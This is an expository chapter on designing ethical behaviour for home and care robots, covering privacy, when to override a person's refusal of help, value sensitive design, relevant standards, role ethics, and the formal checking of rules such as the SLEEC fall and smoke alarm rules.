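Children seem to expect robots to be discreet. Henkel, Baugus and colleagues (2019), in *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy*, report on 142 interviews in which children and teenagers aged 8 to 17 talked about bullying to either an adult or a humanoid robot. The participants thought the robots offered significantly more social protection than the adults. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) describes what this protection meant to 8- to 12-year-olds who were interviewed. Some said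 that the robot wouldn't pass on what they told it, or that it wouldn't judge them as a person would. Of 39 children, 19 were confident that it would keep things private and give them helpful advice.

Two researchers in another room heard everything the children told the robots. They followed each interview through cameras and microphones and chose what the interviewer would say next. The children's confidence was therefore a poor guide to who would hear what they said. These were single conversations in a university laboratory, and a teenager who has lived with a robot for a year may be more suspicious of it, particularly if it has already told his mother something he said.

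Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024), in *Our business, not the robot's*, asked parents and children to discuss such cases together. Their workshop at a science museum used stories about a home robot called Haru. In one, a girl eats an extra cookie, and the families decided whether Haru may tell her parents if they ask. In others, Haru reports a boy's maths mistakes to his teacher, or tells a toy company what kind of car a child would like. Parents tended to adopt the child's decision where they expected children to have more say, as with homework or tidying up toys. When parent and child disagreed, they wrote their own answer instead of choosing yes or no.

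The analysis covers only six families, and the children were mostly younger than the boy in the example. But it suggests that one privacy setting for "the family" would not match what families want. A 15-year-old might accept the robot reporting a fire in his bedroom but be furious if it reports a girlfriend.

The robot could explain in advance what it will pass on, as school counsellors do when they describe the limits of confidentiality. The boy would then know what he was risking by talking to it. But he might decide to say nothing, and then his parents would learn less than before. The robot hears about the bullying because he treats it as a friend, and if it passes the information on to protect him, he may not confide in it again.

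Older people have a similar problem with relatives. In *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) worked with six older adults on rules for what a robot may disclose, and they describe a visitor who asks a robot for information about its owner. They also cite an estimate that as many as 10% of older adults in Canada experience abuse, which can be psychological or financial. If a son asks where his mother keeps her bank papers, and he is the person she needs protection from, the robot should not tell him, whether its role is friend or protector.

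Xi and Oehlberg draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether it is acceptable to share information depends on whom it is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind it is and under what condition they share it. The instruction "Tell the family if something happens" leaves most of these points unspecified. "The robot may tell her sister that she has fallen, if she agrees or doesn't answer" specifies all five, and an engineer could test a robot against it. If designers leave the decision to an AI model, the robot will often report such incidents, since the models that Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested in *ROBOT VALUES* tended to favour safety over privacy.

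### Overriding a competent person's refusal

The woman who has fallen and told her robot not to call anyone is an adult, and adults may normally refuse help. This right depends on competence, which roughly means being able to understand one's situation, weigh the options and communicate a decision. English law presumes that adults are competent and does not treat an unwise decision as proof that they aren't.

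One argument for overriding her is that she may not know how badly she is hurt. Someone on a blood thinner can hit her head and feel well for hours while bleeding inside her skull. If she refuses an ambulance because she wrongly believes she is only bruised, obeying her won't get her what she wants. John Stuart Mill generally opposed coercing people for their own good, but he allowed for such cases in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The possible losses are also very unequal, since she might lose an evening and some dignity to an unnecessary ambulance, but a missed bleed could kill her or leave her unable to make later choices.

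But she knows better than the robot what a hospital stay or a move would mean to her, and she may prefer a small risk of dying in her own flat. Mill's exception doesn't cover her case. He thought that when harm is possible but not certain, one should warn an adult and then let him decide whether to cross the bridge. A robot that has told her about the risk of bleeding has given her that warning. Its designers are also making a rule for thousands of homes, and owners will adapt to it. A woman who has had one unwanted ambulance may switch the robot off before her next bath, and then it can't help her even if she wants it to.

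Both sides would probably want the robot to call for help if she were unconscious or badly confused. They disagree about what it should do if she has heard the risks, appears to understand them and still says no. A robot will have difficulty telling these cases apart. It may mistake speech slurred by pain for confusion, or miss confusion in someone who speaks fluently. Her agreement can also mislead the robot. Given the results of the evacuation experiment, a designer shouldn't assume that a frightened person who accepts a robot's suggestion has thought about it.

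In the example of the walk, the robot's best choice depends on what it can find out about her injury and how much she would mind a call. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that she has a serious hidden injury, and that leaving it untreated would mean a loss of 1,000 to her, while an unwanted call would mean a loss of 10. Staying silent has an expected loss of 20, so the robot should call. If it first asks her whether she hit her head, what day it is and whether she can move both legs, her answers might reduce the chance to 1 in 500. The expected loss from silence would then be 2, and the robot should leave her alone. But if she dreads hospital so much that an unwanted call would mean a loss of 50, silence was the better choice even before the questions. A harm-only robot that considers only injuries assigns no loss to the call, so it always calls.

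The robot can estimate the chance of injury, but it has to learn from her how bad an unwanted call would be. The maker could ask her on a calm day, before any fall, whom the robot should ring, how long it should wait and whether it should call even if she refuses. If she says it should, a robot that overrides her refusal is at least following her instruction. But she may have changed her mind by the time she is on the floor. In medicine, a patient's current wishes usually take priority, and an advance decision about treatment takes effect only when she loses competence.

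A robot built on the same principle would tell her plainly what could be wrong, ask its questions and offer to ring her sister instead of an ambulance. It would keep checking on her and call for help if she stopped answering or became confused. An engineer could turn most of this into a formal rule. Under that rule, a lucid woman would occasionally die of an injury that an ambulance crew would have found, and the maker ought to tell buyers this before selling them the robot as a protector.

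## Taking the robot's values from the people affected and from the duties of its role

A woman's answer about what her robot should do after she falls covers only that situation. Supporters of *value sensitive design*, an approach that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1990s, want makers to ask, before building a robot, about everything it will do. They also want makers to question people who will never own the robot, such as the woman's daughter and visiting nurse.

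### Why ask before building

Every robot has values built into it, even if nobody discussed them. *Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics* (Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel, 2023) gives the example of Pepper, a humanoid robot with rounded edges for safety, few components to keep the price down and large cartoon eyes to make it look pleasant. The manufacturer chose those values, and it is unclear how well they match what Pepper's users care about. A team that skips the interviews therefore builds its own values into the robot.

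The people in a building also know things about it that a design team would struggle to guess. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) reports that residents of a Swiss nursing home didn't mind a robot overtaking them in the corridor, but wanted it to pass on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal. A sudden fright can be dangerous for a frail person, and an engineer given only the word "safety" might have built a robot that never touched residents but still startled them.

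*Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, by Fischer, Seibt and colleagues, describes a project that began with three ideas for a Danish care home: a robot to move laundry and rubbish, one to serve water and encourage residents to drink, and one to guide residents around. An observer then spent 24 hours in the home. During the day, two staff looked after each group of five or six residents and knew them well enough to anticipate what each would like to drink. A robot offering everybody water would probably have been worse than the service the residents already had. The team revised its plans after this and other visits.

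Asking early also saves money. If a maker designs its fall detection around a camera and then learns that people won't undress in front of one, it has to redesign the robot or persuade them to accept the camera. Fischer and colleagues connect their approach to the Collingridge dilemma: people can't foresee a technology's effects while it is easy to change, and by the time they can see the effects, it is hard to change. This is a reason to start early, but it also means people who have never lived with a robot are partly guessing when they answer.

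### From a value to a requirement

A team begins by listing the direct stakeholders, who interact with the robot, and the indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. If an owner tells her robot about her sister's divorce, the sister is an indirect stakeholder. The team then elicits values from both groups, usually through interviews and discussions, and looks for values that conflict. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues describe the next steps in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*. The team identifies the social norms through which each value applies in that setting, links those norms to formal requirements for the system, and records which value each requirement came from.

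A caregiver in the Swiss home said the robot should not discuss family or health in the hallway. Suppose a team is designing a home robot that reminds people to take their medicine, and an owner the team interviews has a similar worry.

| Step | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Value | Privacy |
| Reason | An owner doesn't want her bridge club to hear about her tablets |
| Norm | The robot does not mention health in front of visitors |
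| Requirement | If the robot detects a second person within five metres, or can't tell, it shows the reminder on its screen and says only that there is a message |
| Test | Fifty reminders with a visitor present, ten of them with the visitor in the next room and the door open |

This requirement covers only a small part of privacy. Zhong and Schmiedel distinguish informational privacy (control over personal information), physical privacy (such as whether the robot may enter a bedroom) and social privacy (control over contact with others). One resident didn't want to interact with the robot every day, and a rule about tablets wouldn't help her. The home robot's team would need a separate branch of norms and requirements for each kind of privacy.

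The record is useful when something goes wrong. Schmiedel and colleagues distinguish three repairs, which the example of the tablets can illustrate. If the bridge club hears about the tablets because the robot mistook a visitor for a piece of furniture, the engineers have to fix the implementation. If the owner complains that the robot also goes quiet around her husband, the value was right but the requirement needs rewriting. If she never minded who heard and only wanted the robot to stop nagging her, the team recorded the wrong value and has to interview her again.

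The values people express occasionally change how a robot senses its surroundings. Zhong and Schmiedel describe earlier research by Kim and colleagues on a robot that watches for falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about dignity and wanted filming to stop if the older person asked, while caregivers thought watching was part of their duty. The researchers responded with software that works out the positions of a person's joints, so the robot doesn't have to store pictures of someone in the bath. This removes one objection to watching, but it won't satisfy a person who wants to bathe unobserved.

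### What people in a Swiss nursing home wanted

Zhong and Schmiedel studied a planned companion robot that would take residents to therapy appointments. It would find the resident, remind her of the appointment, walk with her to the therapy room, keep her company on the way and hand her over to the therapist. They recruited 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

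Interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Participants first answered open questions about what mattered at each stage of the trip, with and without a robot. They then received 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and chose the three most important for each of the robot's six tasks. The researchers also held two 90-minute discussions, one mostly with staff and one with residents, who watched a real robot demonstrate parts of the job.

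The analysis produced 22 values. Fourteen came from the cards, each of which participants chose at least once, and eight came from participants' own answers, including individuality, collaboration, efficiency and humour. The researchers take the selection of every card as confirmation of their list, but this is weak confirmation. Each interviewee chose three cards for each of six tasks, and with 18 choices per person, a card would have to be very unappealing for nobody to pick it. The added values are more informative, because individuality, meaning attention to each resident's needs and preferences, was missing from the cards but became the second most mentioned value, after competence.

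How often participants mentioned a value is a poor measure of its importance, however. They mentioned safety more often than autonomy, but safety matters throughout the walk, while autonomy came up mainly when a resident refused to go. All the groups agreed that the resident should have the final say in that case. The staff, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to try to motivate her first, but the residents did not stress this.

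Participants saw the robot as both a tool and a social partner. As a tool, they expected it to pass information between care staff and therapists. As a social partner, they expected it to encourage and entertain residents, work as a teammate of the staff and be a companion who keeps residents from harm. In this home, "companion" therefore included part of the protector's job. Zhong and Schmiedel point out that people judge tools by qualities such as ease of use and social partners by qualities such as warmth, so the robot has to do well on both. The two roles can also conflict. Residents expected their conversations with the robot to stay confidential, and caregivers broadly agreed, but made an exception for information about a resident's physical or mental condition.

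All of this comes from one home and one task, and from before the robot was in use. Residents may care about different things once they have walked to therapy with it many times.

### Expert checklists and people who had not thought about it

Few teams have time to identify values from scratch, so some researchers have collected them in advance. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, explain how they developed the HRI Value Compass, the online guide whose page on connectedness was discussed earlier. They searched for research from 2006 to 2023 on social robots in health care, education and homes, and narrowed 734 records to 43 papers. They copied 235 passages about values from these papers and sorted them into 24 topics under nine values.

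Six experts in philosophy and the ethics of technology then revised the list in two online discussions. They replaced equality with equity, because treating everyone identically can be unfair to people with different needs. They also separated autonomy, which they took to mean thinking and deciding without outside influence, from agency, which in the final list covers physical freedom. For example, a robot that blocks the front door restricts its owner's agency, while one that talks her out of leaving may threaten her autonomy. The final list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare.

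The designer enters who will use the robot, where and why, and the web tool then shows questions about each topic, with links to the papers behind it. Many topics come in opposed pairs. Under connectedness, for example, the designer has to consider whether the robot could bring people together and whether it could replace them. A pilot with 20 researchers tested the tool on written scenarios, but did not test whether it leads to better robots.

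The Compass is better used to prompt interviews than to replace them. Nearly all the literature behind it is Western, and no residents, parents or children took part in the expert discussions. Its values and topics don't include calmness, which every group in the Swiss home considered important. It also has no negative topics under welfare, the value that includes physical safety. Abbo and colleagues suggest that writers may not have considered social robots capable enough to be dangerous. A team building a protector would have to add those topics itself.

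Interviews also have a weakness, because people may not have thought about the question. For *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme held discussions in 2023 with 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29. A facilitator explained the idea of a value-aware robot, for example a vacuum cleaner that goes quiet during an important call, and the participants designed their own. They then considered how privacy, trust and safety might matter, and wrote a short imaginary review. Twelve of the 17 reviews were positive, and eight described coming home to find the housework and dinner done. Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that people are largely unconcerned that a robot's behaviour might not match their own values because they are unaware of the possibility.

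This conclusion is partly an interpretation, since the participants did worry about privacy and about robots hurting someone. They were also young, and none had lived with the robot they described. But many groups changed their designs once they thought through concrete situations. One group had planned a silent, discreet robot, then decided that bystanders ought to know it was there. This favours taking people through the robot's job step by step, as the Swiss interviews did, over asking them to name their values.

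### What the standards ask for and what they leave behind

Two published standards give engineers a more formal way to do this work. IEEE 7000-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during design but leaves the choice of values to the design team. The team describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect. It then elicits values by asking what benefits and harms the system could bring, how it could affect people's character, and which duties it might breach. The team ranks these values, derives ethical requirements from them, uses the requirements to guide the design and the treatment of risks, and keeps stakeholders informed.

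BS 8611:2023, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, centres on the *ethical hazard*, a potential source of ethical harm, such as a robot that deceives its user or encourages her to depend on it. Designers look for these hazards, estimate the risk from each, reduce it and check whether the reduction worked. Engineers already handle physical hazards such as crushing and electric shock this way, so a company can add emotional dependence to a procedure it knows.

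For the medicine robot, a team using IEEE 7000 would have a value register, which records the values it found and how it ranked them, and the requirements it derived from them. A team following BS 8611 would have a risk assessment, in which "visitors overhear health information" might be listed with the screen message meant to prevent it. An auditor could use these documents to find out whether the team had interviewed any relatives, or why it had accepted a particular risk. She would also need test results to know whether the robot avoids saying health information aloud when visitors are present.

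### Duties that follow from a relationship

Designers can work out what a role requires from the relationships it involves, as well as by asking people what they value. Qin Zhu, Tom Williams, Ruchen Wen and their colleagues start from Confucian role ethics, in which a person's duties follow from relationships, such as those between parent and child or between friends. In this view, people become good by living these roles well and reflecting on them. A robot's designer would begin by asking what relationship the robot has with each person in the room. A home robot might owe discretion to its owner and courtesy to her visitor, but not have to answer his questions about her bank papers.

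Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, consider how this approach could shape a robot's reasoning, speech and actions. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian robot ethics*, argue that, besides making the robot behave well, designers should create an environment in which the people around it can develop their own virtues. This would make a friend robot responsible for how its owner treats other people as well as for her mood. Measuring her engagement with the robot would not show how she treats others.

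Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, turned the idea into a program. Each norm has a context, a relationship, and an action that is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. The norm that a teacher should not give a student answers during an exam looks like this for a robot called Nao and a student called Jesse:

taking_exam(Jesse) ∧ Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student) ⇒ Forbidden: give_answer(Nao, Jesse)

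When Jesse asks for an answer, the program searches for a norm that forbids giving it and whose context and relationship match the information the program has. If it finds such a norm, the robot refuses. Because the norm lists the relationship separately from the context, the robot can explain its refusal by mentioning the exam, its role as a teacher, both or neither.

Wen, Han and Williams tested these four explanations online with 120 people, using 16 videos set in an office, an exam room, a machine shop and a conference room. In the conference room, somebody asks the robot to make sure that Alex doesn't find out about a meeting, and in the role-based version it replies that a good friend would not hide information from another friend. Participants rated their trust in the robot, how intelligent it seemed and how confident they were that they understood it. The researchers conclude that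 how well each explanation works depends on a detailed model of the person listening. So the experiment doesn't support a general instruction that robots explain refusals by appealing to their role.

In a larger set of experiments, *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues tested whether role-based language changes what people do. They recruited 316 people who do small paid tasks online and had them do a task twice. In between, a robot encouraged participants to pay attention to their work, appealing either to the rule or to what a good worker does, while a control group received no moral encouragement. The researchers measured accuracy, time spent, attitudes and intentions. They ran four versions of the experiment, mainly to see whether the timing of the attitude questionnaire mattered, since answering it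 might itself make people reflect.

They had expected the appeal to a rule to work better in such a short session. Their main findings are tentative. Role-based language may work better when people can reflect on ethical principles, and practising afterwards may help it improve their conduct. The four experiments had three conditions each, with only about 26 people per condition on average. Paying attention to an online task is also very different from deciding how to treat an ageing parent.

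The approach also inherits problems from its source. Williams and Yifei Zhu (2026) acknowledge the strictly patriarchal origins of Confucian role ethics and propose a feminist correction. This is a practical concern in the home. Two of the design groups in the Italian study thought that a robot should work out whom to obey from the family hierarchy. If a son controls his mother's money, such a robot might learn to obey him.

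### When the values conflict

The main objection to both approaches is that a list of values doesn't determine what the robot should do when two of them conflict, and it can't show that the robot will do it. When the boy tells the family robot about being bullied, a norm of loyalty may forbid the robot to tell his mother if it is his friend. If it is also her friend, the norm in the conference-room video may forbid it to hide something so important from her. Staying silent doesn't avoid the choice, because it hides the bullying. The program by Wen, Han and Williams can report that telling her and staying silent each break a norm, but its search has no step for choosing between them.

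Designers can rank the values in advance. Zhong and Schmiedel describe Sorell and Draper's framework for robots that help older people at home, which ranks autonomy first. When older people and carers discussed cases where the values conflicted, they supported this ranking except where safety was at risk. Most of the cases in which a robot protector would need the ranking fall under that exception.

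In the Swiss home, one caregiver said that some residents shouldn't walk back from therapy alone and that safety came first. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept their decision and then notify staff so that they can step in. This may be a good compromise, but the researchers had to propose it themselves because the interviews didn't resolve the disagreement. A resident who insists on walking alone may also be annoyed when staff step in.

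Dignum and colleagues warn that participation can lead stakeholders to accept a result without making it morally acceptable. The result also depends on who takes part. In the Swiss study, staff outnumbered residents by 13 to five, so a team that simply counted opinions could favour what makes the staff's work easier. Fischer and colleagues criticize value sensitive design for failing to separate useful qualities, such as efficiency, from ethical values. They propose a stricter test, under which social robots may do only what humans should do but cannot. A water-serving robot might fail that test in a home whose staff have time to bring the drinks.

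Supporters can reply that elicitation is meant for validation, not for proving how a robot behaves. Engineers need rules before they can prove that a robot follows them, and interviews can supply the rules and many of the exceptions. If a resident expected the robot to keep her condition private, a proof that it always reports her condition to staff would not reassure her.

They can also reply that it is better to discover a conflict in an interview than when the robot is already in somebody's bathroom. Designers can reduce some conflicts by changing the robot, as Kim and colleagues did when they replaced stored images with joint positions. In other conflicts, somebody still has to decide whose wishes the robot will override, and a good record will show who decided and why. Residents and their families need to see that record to challenge the decision. IEEE 7000 includes a process for sharing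 such information with stakeholders, but the standard is voluntary, so a maker can sell a companion robot without following it.

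## Writing values as rules and proving that the robot follows them

A team that has finished its interviews can write the norms it collected as rules that a computer can process. A study led by Beverley Townsend gives one such rule for a nursing-home robot. When a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them unless she is undressed. If she is undressed, it keeps them closed and tells her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. A resident's daughter who reads this rule might object that her mother would be mortified if anyone saw her undressed, however upset she was. The team can then change the last clause before it deploys the robot.

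Writing a robot's values as rules lets people who can't read code find out what it will do and argue about it. A computer can also search the rules for contradictions, and engineers can prove that a model of the robot obeys them in every situation the model contains. Both checks can be done before anyone is alone with the robot, and they can cover situations that nobody would stage in a trial, such as a kitchen fire while a woman lies on the floor with a broken hip. Rules can also help explain the robot's actions afterwards. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that drivers tolerate a satnav that chooses strange routes without explanation, but that people are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy and can't give a reason.

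### What "unless" means to a computer

Before a computer can use the curtain rule, someone has to translate it into logic, and the word "unless" makes this harder. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) give the example of Ana, who attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. If Ana isn't in Rome, she attends. Many listeners would also conclude that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome, but that doesn't follow, because she might join remotely. Similarly, "open the curtains unless the resident is undressed" doesn't specify what the robot should do when the resident is undressed. The people writing the rule have to add that instruction, which is why each exception comes with an "in which case".

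The full curtain rule translates into three statements, where ∧ means "and" and → means "if that holds, then":

- asked ∧ dressed → open the curtains
- asked ∧ not dressed ∧ not distressed → keep them closed and explain
- asked ∧ not dressed ∧ distressed → open the curtains

A standard logic program can now work out the robot's obligation from what it has sensed. The order of the exceptions matters, because in this translation each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do. This is harmless in the curtain rule but causes problems in a longer rule for a rehabilitation robot, discussed below.

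### Ranking principles and proving that an agent follows the ranking

Researchers developed some of the first proofs of this kind for aircraft. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) studied software agents that control unmanned vehicles. They wrote the agent's highest-level program in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. A "belief" is an entry in the agent's store of information, such as "the brakes have failed". The same four researchers had described a prototype in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*.

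The prototype uses its ordinary plans as long as one of them works. If none does, it requests new plans from a planner, which labels each with the principles it might break. The principles are ranked by number, and breaking a higher-numbered one is worse. The prototype compares plans by their most serious breach and considers less serious breaches only to break ties.

In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right.

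| Plan | What it might damage or hit, with the rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself (1), the runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Itself (1), the member of staff (3) | 3 |
| Carry straight on | The manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. To prove that it always chooses this way, the researchers used model checking, which automatically searches all of a model's behaviours for one that breaks a stated property. They applied it to another scenario, in which an intruding aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any moment. The properties required that whenever the agent chose a plan that broke a principle, every plan it had not yet tried broke a principle at least as serious. The checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property.

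The 2016 paper proves only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs", and the proof takes the ranking as given. The shortened program code printed in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* lists the four runway ranks in reverse, with damage to the agent's own aircraft as 4 and a collision with the manned aircraft as 1. This is probably a slip, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But an agent that ran this code would carry straight on towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it follows its ranking would still succeed.

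A ranking of this kind is also crude for use in a home, because Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan might break a principle, not how badly or how probably. If a team ranked "do not leave an injury untreated" above "do not override a refusal", the robot would call an ambulance after every fall that carried any risk of injury, even if the person refused, much as the harm-only robot blocked every walk. If the ranking were reversed, the robot would never call an ambulance for someone who refused one.

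Later work moved from aircraft to robots. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) concerns Winfield's consequence engine, the simulator that steered a small robot into another robot's path to keep the other robot out of a hole. To check the engine, the researchers replaced its numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it.

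*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes another check, on a robot that ranked its options by Asimov's laws. The model checker tried every way two or three options could compare under each law. It confirmed, for example, that the robot broke the Third Law only when every other option broke the First or Second. Dennis and Fisher stress that the check did not show whether Asimov's laws match what the people affected want.

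### A house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher use a fault from their own work to argue that a proof can still be useful when the people affected can read the rules and approve them. They had programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. Roughly, the principle permits an action with some bad consequences if the good outweighs the bad, nobody intends the bad, and the bad is not the means of achieving the good.

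The house had to respond to a fire at night. It could turn on the lights, which scored −1 because they use electricity, and tell people to leave, which scored +10 because it would make them safe. The total of +9 favored evacuation, but people needed the lights on to see their way out. A slightly bad consequence was therefore the means to a good one, so the principle ruled out the evacuation.

Most people who read the rules for the house would probably have approved them. The programmers missed the fault too, and afterwards they couldn't agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the electricity as a side effect of having the lights on, so that the bad consequence is no longer a means of reaching safety. Dennis and Fisher recommend stating some outcomes separately, such as "in a fire, the house always evacuates, by day or night", and checking the system against them.

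### Five stages from a principle to a robot

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of checking with eliciting values. The paper expresses norms as *SLEEC rules*, named after the five kinds of norm in its title. Its example is ALMI, a project that used TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, to support a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The project worked with possible users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two jobs for the robot: helping to cook a simple pasta dish, and calling emergency support after a fall or a fire.

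| Stage | What the team does | Example from ALMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | Lists what the robot can sense and do | It can detect a person on the floor and call for help |
| 2. Elicitation | Works out rules with users, lawyers, ethicists and others | Respect for autonomy becomes a rule about assent |
| 3. Well-formedness | Searches the rules for conflicts and other faults | A refusal of help clashes with a smoke alarm |
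| 4. Implementation | Builds the rules into training data and into guards that constrain the running robot | A guard blocks an emergency call that a rule forbids |
| 5. Verification | Compares a model of the design with the rules | One design calls for help too late |

The list of capabilities and the list of norms affect each other. A camera that can detect falls also films visitors, so the robot needs privacy rules. If a robot can tell that someone is unwell, a duty of care implies that it needs a way to get help.

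The team chooses a proxy to connect a principle to a capability. ALMI's proxy for autonomy is assent, which the robot detects through voice recognition. This proxy has the same weakness as using minutes of conversation to measure friendship, because a person can assent without having made a free or informed choice.

Teams can return to earlier stages as often as they need. If they can't complete a stage, perhaps because the people affected never agree, the process ends without a robot. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome because it keeps a machine that could violate people's norms out of their homes, though a company that has already spent two years on the robot may disagree.

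### The care robot's three rules

A SLEEC rule has this form, and the parts in brackets are optional:

when *trigger* [and *condition*] then *response* [within *time*] [unless *exception* [then *other response*]]

The "unless" part is called a *defeater*. If its condition holds, the robot gives the other response instead of the normal one, and if there is no other response, the rule doesn't apply. The table divides the three rules that Calinescu and colleagues print for ALMI into these parts:

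| Rule | Trigger | Response | Time limit | Exception | Other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser | 10 minutes | userOccupied | RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport | 2 minutes | – | – |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport | 4 minutes | not humanAssents | not CallEmergencySupport, for 4 minutes |

Names that start with a capital letter are events, and names that start with a lowercase letter are measures, which the robot reads when it needs them.

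R1 requires the robot to remind someone with a poor memory about lunch without interrupting her during something private. However, it sets no time limit on "later". If she were on the phone whenever the robot checked, she could miss lunch altogether without the robot breaking R1.

R2 has no defeater, so the robot must call emergency support within two minutes of any smoke alarm, even if the smoke comes from burnt toast and she is there fanning it away from the detector. This might happen fairly often with a robot that helps with cooking.

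Under R3, if the woman on the floor agrees to a call, the robot must make it within four minutes. If she doesn't agree, it must not call for four minutes.

### Two faults in three rules

Each of the three rules looks sensible and gives a clear instruction. But suppose the woman falls at 12:00 and refuses help, so R3 forbids a call until 12:04, and then the smoke alarm goes off.

| Alarm | R2 requires a call by | R3 allows a call from | Can the robot obey both? |
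|---|---|---|---|
| 12:01 | 12:03 | 12:04 | No |
| 12:03 | 12:05 | 12:04 | Yes, by calling between 12:04 and 12:05 |

The robot cannot obey both printed rules if the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall. A later alarm delays the call but still leaves time for it. Calinescu and colleagues give different figures in their prose, where the ban lasts three minutes and the clash arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. With a three-minute ban, the clash would be unavoidable only if the alarm sounded in the first minute.

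They fix this by shortening the ban to one minute. Even if the alarm sounds at the moment she falls, the robot still has from 12:01 to 12:02 to call. The rules can still conflict if the robot is slow. If the alarm sounds 90 seconds before she falls and refuses help, and the robot hasn't called by then, the ban covers the last 30 seconds before R2's deadline. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this.

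The other fault arises when a woman is unconscious. She can't assent, so "not humanAssents" is true for her, just as it is for a woman who says no. R3 therefore cancels the duty to call and forbids a call for four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot can never call for an unresponsive person. Read literally, the printed rule forbids the call only for those four minutes. The robot may call after that, but nothing requires it to, so a robot that does only what its rules require would leave her on the floor.

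To repair this, they add a measure, userResponsive, so the robot has to find out whether she can respond, for example by asking whether she is okay. The revised rule, R3', contains both repairs and keeps the trigger and the four-minute deadline. Its exception now applies only if the person doesn't assent and userResponsive is true, and the ban on calling then lasts one minute instead of four.

| The person on the floor | R3 | R3' |
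|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Must call within 4 minutes | Must call within 4 minutes |
| Doesn't respond | Must not call for 4 minutes, then may | Must call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but doesn't agree | Must not call for 4 minutes, then may | Must not call for 1 minute, then may |

The last row covers the conscious woman who tells her robot to call nobody. R3' forbids a call for one minute, and after that it neither requires nor forbids one. A robot that calls an ambulance at 12:02 complies, and so does one that makes no call all night. Whoever writes the rest of the software therefore decides whether the robot calls, perhaps without noticing.

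Calinescu and colleagues also cut the ban protecting her refusal from four minutes to one to make room for the smoke alarm. They could have let the alarm override the ban instead, and they describe a guard in the finished robot that does this. With that priority written into the rules, the ban could have stayed at four minutes or become much longer.

To settle the matter, a team could add one rule requiring the robot to ask again within five minutes of a refusal and another requiring it to call within one minute if she stops responding. The second rule would have caused a new conflict under the original R3. If she refused and then fainted a minute after the fall, the robot would have to call by 12:02 but couldn't until 12:04. R3' removes this conflict. Any added rule can conflict with existing ones, which is a good reason to have a computer check them.

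### How the tools find such faults

Calinescu and colleagues describe two methods, one for faults that involve a pair of rules and one for faults that involve the whole set. To check pairs, a tool translates each rule into a *process algebra*, a notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it allows. The version used here, tock-CSP, includes an event called "tock" that marks the passing of one unit of time. In this notation, R2 allows any sequence in which no more than two tocks separate a smoke alarm from a call.

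A model checker called FDR then explores the sequences of events that two rules allow together. For R2 and R3, one such sequence is a fall, a refusal, a tock, an alarm and two more tocks. R2 then requires a call before another tock, but R3 forbids the call. Any next event would break a rule, so the tool reports a conflict and the events that led to it. It also reports redundant rules. If a lawyer added a rule that the robot must call within five minutes of a smoke alarm, R2 would make it redundant.

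The other tool, LEGOS, analyses the whole set of rules at once by *satisfiability checking*. It looks for a sequence of events that obeys every rule, or proves that none exists, much as a computer might check whether a school timetable is possible. The team can add a function that the robot must be able to perform, such as calling for help when a person is unresponsive. If no sequence satisfies both this requirement and the rules, the rules are too restrictive. The team can also describe something that must never happen. If it can happen in a sequence that obeys every rule, the rules are insufficient. LEGOS translates its proof back into the rule language, so that a nurse or a lawyer can see which rules are responsible.

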